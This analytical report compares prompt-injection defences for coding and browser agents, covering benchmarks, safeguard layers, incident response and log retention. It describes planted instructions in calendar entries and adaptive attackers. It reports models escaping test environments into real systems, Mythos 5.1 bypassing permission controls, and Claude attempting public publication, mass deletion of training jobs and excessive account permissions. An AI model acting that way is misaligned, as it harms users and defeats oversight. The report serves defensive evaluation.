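Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times, and Anthropic had no access to them. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as theft of sensitive data or financial fraud.

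| Agent | Mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | No permission checks | 19.03% |

In auto mode, Claude Code combines the prompt-injection probe with the action check, so the zero is their combined result. Auto-review is Codex's action check.

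The Claude models resisted almost every attack without these safeguards. If the average success rate of 0.09% covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which left auto mode only about two attacks to prevent. The difference between two and zero could easily be chance. The result is good evidence that the models resisted these particular attacks, but almost no evidence of how much detection adds.

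Auto-review reduced successful attacks on Codex by 69%, from 137 in 720 attempts to 42. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review did worse than the Claude models without any permission checks, so the model's own resistance mattered more in this test than the layer around it.

The 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and ten runs of one scenario are closer to one repeated attack than to ten different ones. Counting only the scenarios, zero successes is compatible with up to about 4% of similar scenarios being vulnerable. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be up to about 0.4%.

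The attacks were also fixed. Their designers had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to the tested models or to auto mode. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacker succeeded in 31% of tasks against Sonnet 5. In August 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported successful attacks in small samples.

Other factors limit the comparison between the two products. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a lower one. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Anthropic paid for the evaluation and used it to promote its own product, though it disclosed these details.

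Apollo Research's tests are more informative about the action check, because Apollo inserted attacks directly into records of coding sessions. The check was therefore tested on every attack, including those that a well-trained model would have ignored, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic's improvements. That 7% cannot be multiplied by the 0.09% from Trajectory Labs to give an overall success rate of about six in 100,000 attempts, because the few attacks that work on a well-trained model may also be the hardest for the check to detect.

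### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the earlier Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

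These figures do not fully support the headline. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%, and some attacks still worked outside the browser in the Gray Swan test.

To measure what safeguards add, researchers need to test the same model with and without them. Anthropic did this for its Chrome extension, using an automated attacker that combined known techniques. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives rates per individual attack, each based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

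| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, but the improved ones reduced its attack success rate by more than 80%. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers that scan web content and the guidance the model receives after they detect an attack. The results do not separate the effects of the two changes, so better guidance may have contributed as much as better detection.

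These models offer a better test of the safeguards than the models Trajectory Labs used, because more attacks succeeded without protection. With the improved safeguards, the success rate was 14–20% of what it had been without any, depending on the model. This range is only a rough estimate of the safeguards' miss rate on attacks that the model would have followed, because the attacker adapted to each configuration and so the attacks differed. Anthropic considers a success rate of about 1% a meaningful risk, since an attacker can try many times.

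The type of task can matter more than the safeguards. VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Task | Attempts | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0% | not reported |
| Using a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | not reported |
| Using a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The 17.8% here is an attack success rate, and it is the same as Horizon-Labs' miss rate only by coincidence. For the graphical tasks, the model used extended thinking, reasoning at length before acting.

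If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 98% of attackers would succeed within 20 attempts. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was much lower, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. An operator therefore cannot extrapolate the risk of repeated attempts from the success rate of a single attempt. The safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the successes at 200 attempts, a much smaller reduction than the improved safeguards achieved in the browser test.

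These results concern Anthropic's models, but other companies' models are also vulnerable. The security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that attacks in its benchmark of long office tasks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing such weaknesses, but the claim fits the results of other adaptive tests.

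### How four companies arrange their layers

As a first layer of defence, Anthropic trains Claude on injections in simulated web pages and rewards it for recognising them and refusing to comply. A second layer of classifiers scans untrusted content before Claude reads it, including for manipulated images and deceptive buttons. In Claude Code, the action check adds a third layer. Anthropic also employs people to attack its browser agent, and finds that they discover new kinds of attack more reliably than automated systems do.

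OpenAI relies more on safety training than on screening, and Codex adds Auto-review. Because Auto-review weighs risk as well as authorisation, it makes the agent more useful but may let an attacker cause minor harm.

Google trains Gemini to resist attacks and also offers Model Armor, which developers can place in front of a model. Since adaptive attacks usually get past Model Armor, an agent that uses it still depends heavily on its other defences.

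Microsoft 365 Copilot combines a detector with fixed rules on links and outgoing connections. EchoLeak and ReLeak found routes that these rules did not close.

The companies' last layers therefore fail in different ways. Claude Code and Codex use a model to judge whether an action is acceptable, and the model can misjudge what the user agreed to. Copilot's fixed rules apply the same test every time, but an attacker needs only one permitted route. Adding a model's judgement to fixed rules could stop some of these attacks, provided the model detects when a permitted route carries data it should not.

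### From an alert to a response

Suppose a detector flags the planted sentence in Emma's calendar. The harness can withhold the entry, or it can pass it on with a warning and let the action check stop the email. Either response protects Emma at that moment, but the same outsider may have sent invitations to her colleagues, and an earlier invitation may have gone unnoticed.

Someone has to decide which alerts to investigate. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions contained at least one blocked action. Most of the blocked actions were probably ordinary mistakes by the agent, and a security team could not investigate them all. A blocked action that follows a flagged tool output deserves more attention than either event alone, because two layers with different information both found a problem.

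#### Preserving the record

The outsider can edit or delete the calendar entry at any time, so the company's own record of the task may be the only evidence. The alert therefore has to trigger a hold on that record before routine deletion removes it.

Retention periods can be short. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, customers who use Fable models must by default let Anthropic retain data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A company that discovers a suspicious email two months later would need to have kept its own log. A planned alternative would run automated monitoring on prompts and responses stored in the customer's own systems.

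#### Searching past logs

Once investigators have found the planted sentence, they can search for it in older tool outputs. An exact search finds only identical copies, so they should also search for the outsider's account, the destination of the email and the sequence of tools the agent used.

Anthropic's search for a different kind of incident shows how difficult such a review can be. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, this disclosure prompted the company to review its past tests. It found three cases, none involving prompt injection, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was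 in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the review continued:

1. Anthropic used an AI agent to search for tests in which Claude might have had internet access, then scanned about 141,000 records. This led to the three cases.
2. In August, while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth case, from January.
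3. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million.
4. Claude reviewed the flagged records. It found the four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The original search mistakenly left out the records containing the fourth case, so a better reviewer would not have found it. The wider search has a similar limitation, since Claude examined only the 2% of records that the first scan had flagged. The wider search found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but four are too few to estimate how many others it might have missed.

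The fourth case also took about seven months to surface. If Anthropic had deleted its records after six months, the minimum retention period in the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the evidence would have been gone.

#### Limiting access and updating the defences

During the investigation, the operator can restrict what the agent can do. In Emma's case, this could mean turning off the email function or requiring her approval for messages to outside addresses. If planted text may have entered the agent's memory, the operator also needs to remove the affected entries, or the instruction could affect later tasks. Revoking stolen passwords and access keys limits what the attacker can do with them, but does not recover data that has already left.

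The operator then has to fix the gap without creating another. Blocking the exact sentence is quick, but it does little against a reworded version. In Apollo Research's work with Anthropic, a broader update to the action check was tested on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The updated check caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A test limited to the newly reported attack would not have revealed those errors. Harmless tasks also belong in the test, because an update that catches more attacks may interrupt more ordinary work.

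Changing a policy is sometimes more reliable than improving a detector. Organisations can add to the list of actions that Claude Code's check should never approve. Similarly, if Emma's company never wants a calendar assistant to contact outsiders, it can prohibit this instead of trying to recognise every instruction that might lead to it.

### Detecting an attack afterwards or blocking it live

Detection is likely to be easier after an attack than during it. A live check has to produce a result within seconds, often before the agent's purpose is clear. An investigator can read the whole task, see what the agent did with the planted text and compare it with other tasks. A later review can also use a larger model, or new information about an attack that nobody recognised at the time. A false alarm during later review takes up some of the reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user.

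Anthropic's search was practical because a retrospective review can take days. No company could make users wait while a system compared each of their tasks with 481 million others. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught the cases in which Mythos 5.1 had bypassed permission controls.

Later detection can also make live blocking more effective against an attacker who needs several attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the operator notices a failed attempt with probability q and then shuts the attacker out. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

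s / (s + (1 − s)q).

A persistent attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt eventually succeeds if nobody reads the log. If the operator notices even 5% of the failures, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being noticed drops to about 17%. This benefit disappears if the attacker can practise on a separate copy of the product, as Zenity did with its replica of McKinsey's agent, because the victim's log would then contain only the final attack.

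The main objection to relying on later detection is that some actions cannot be undone. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In the first, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. In the second, it tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs software) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, a user asked for permission to read billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account.

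Someone who noticed the excessive permissions an hour later could have revoked them, perhaps before any harm occurred. But removing the report from the public site would not have erased copies others had already made, and restarting the training jobs would not have recovered the lost computing time.

Auto mode therefore focuses its live checks on actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and leaves edits to project files unchecked. This works well when an action's consequences are easy to predict. It is less reliable when an action that looks reversible, such as editing a file that another program automatically publishes, has permanent effects.
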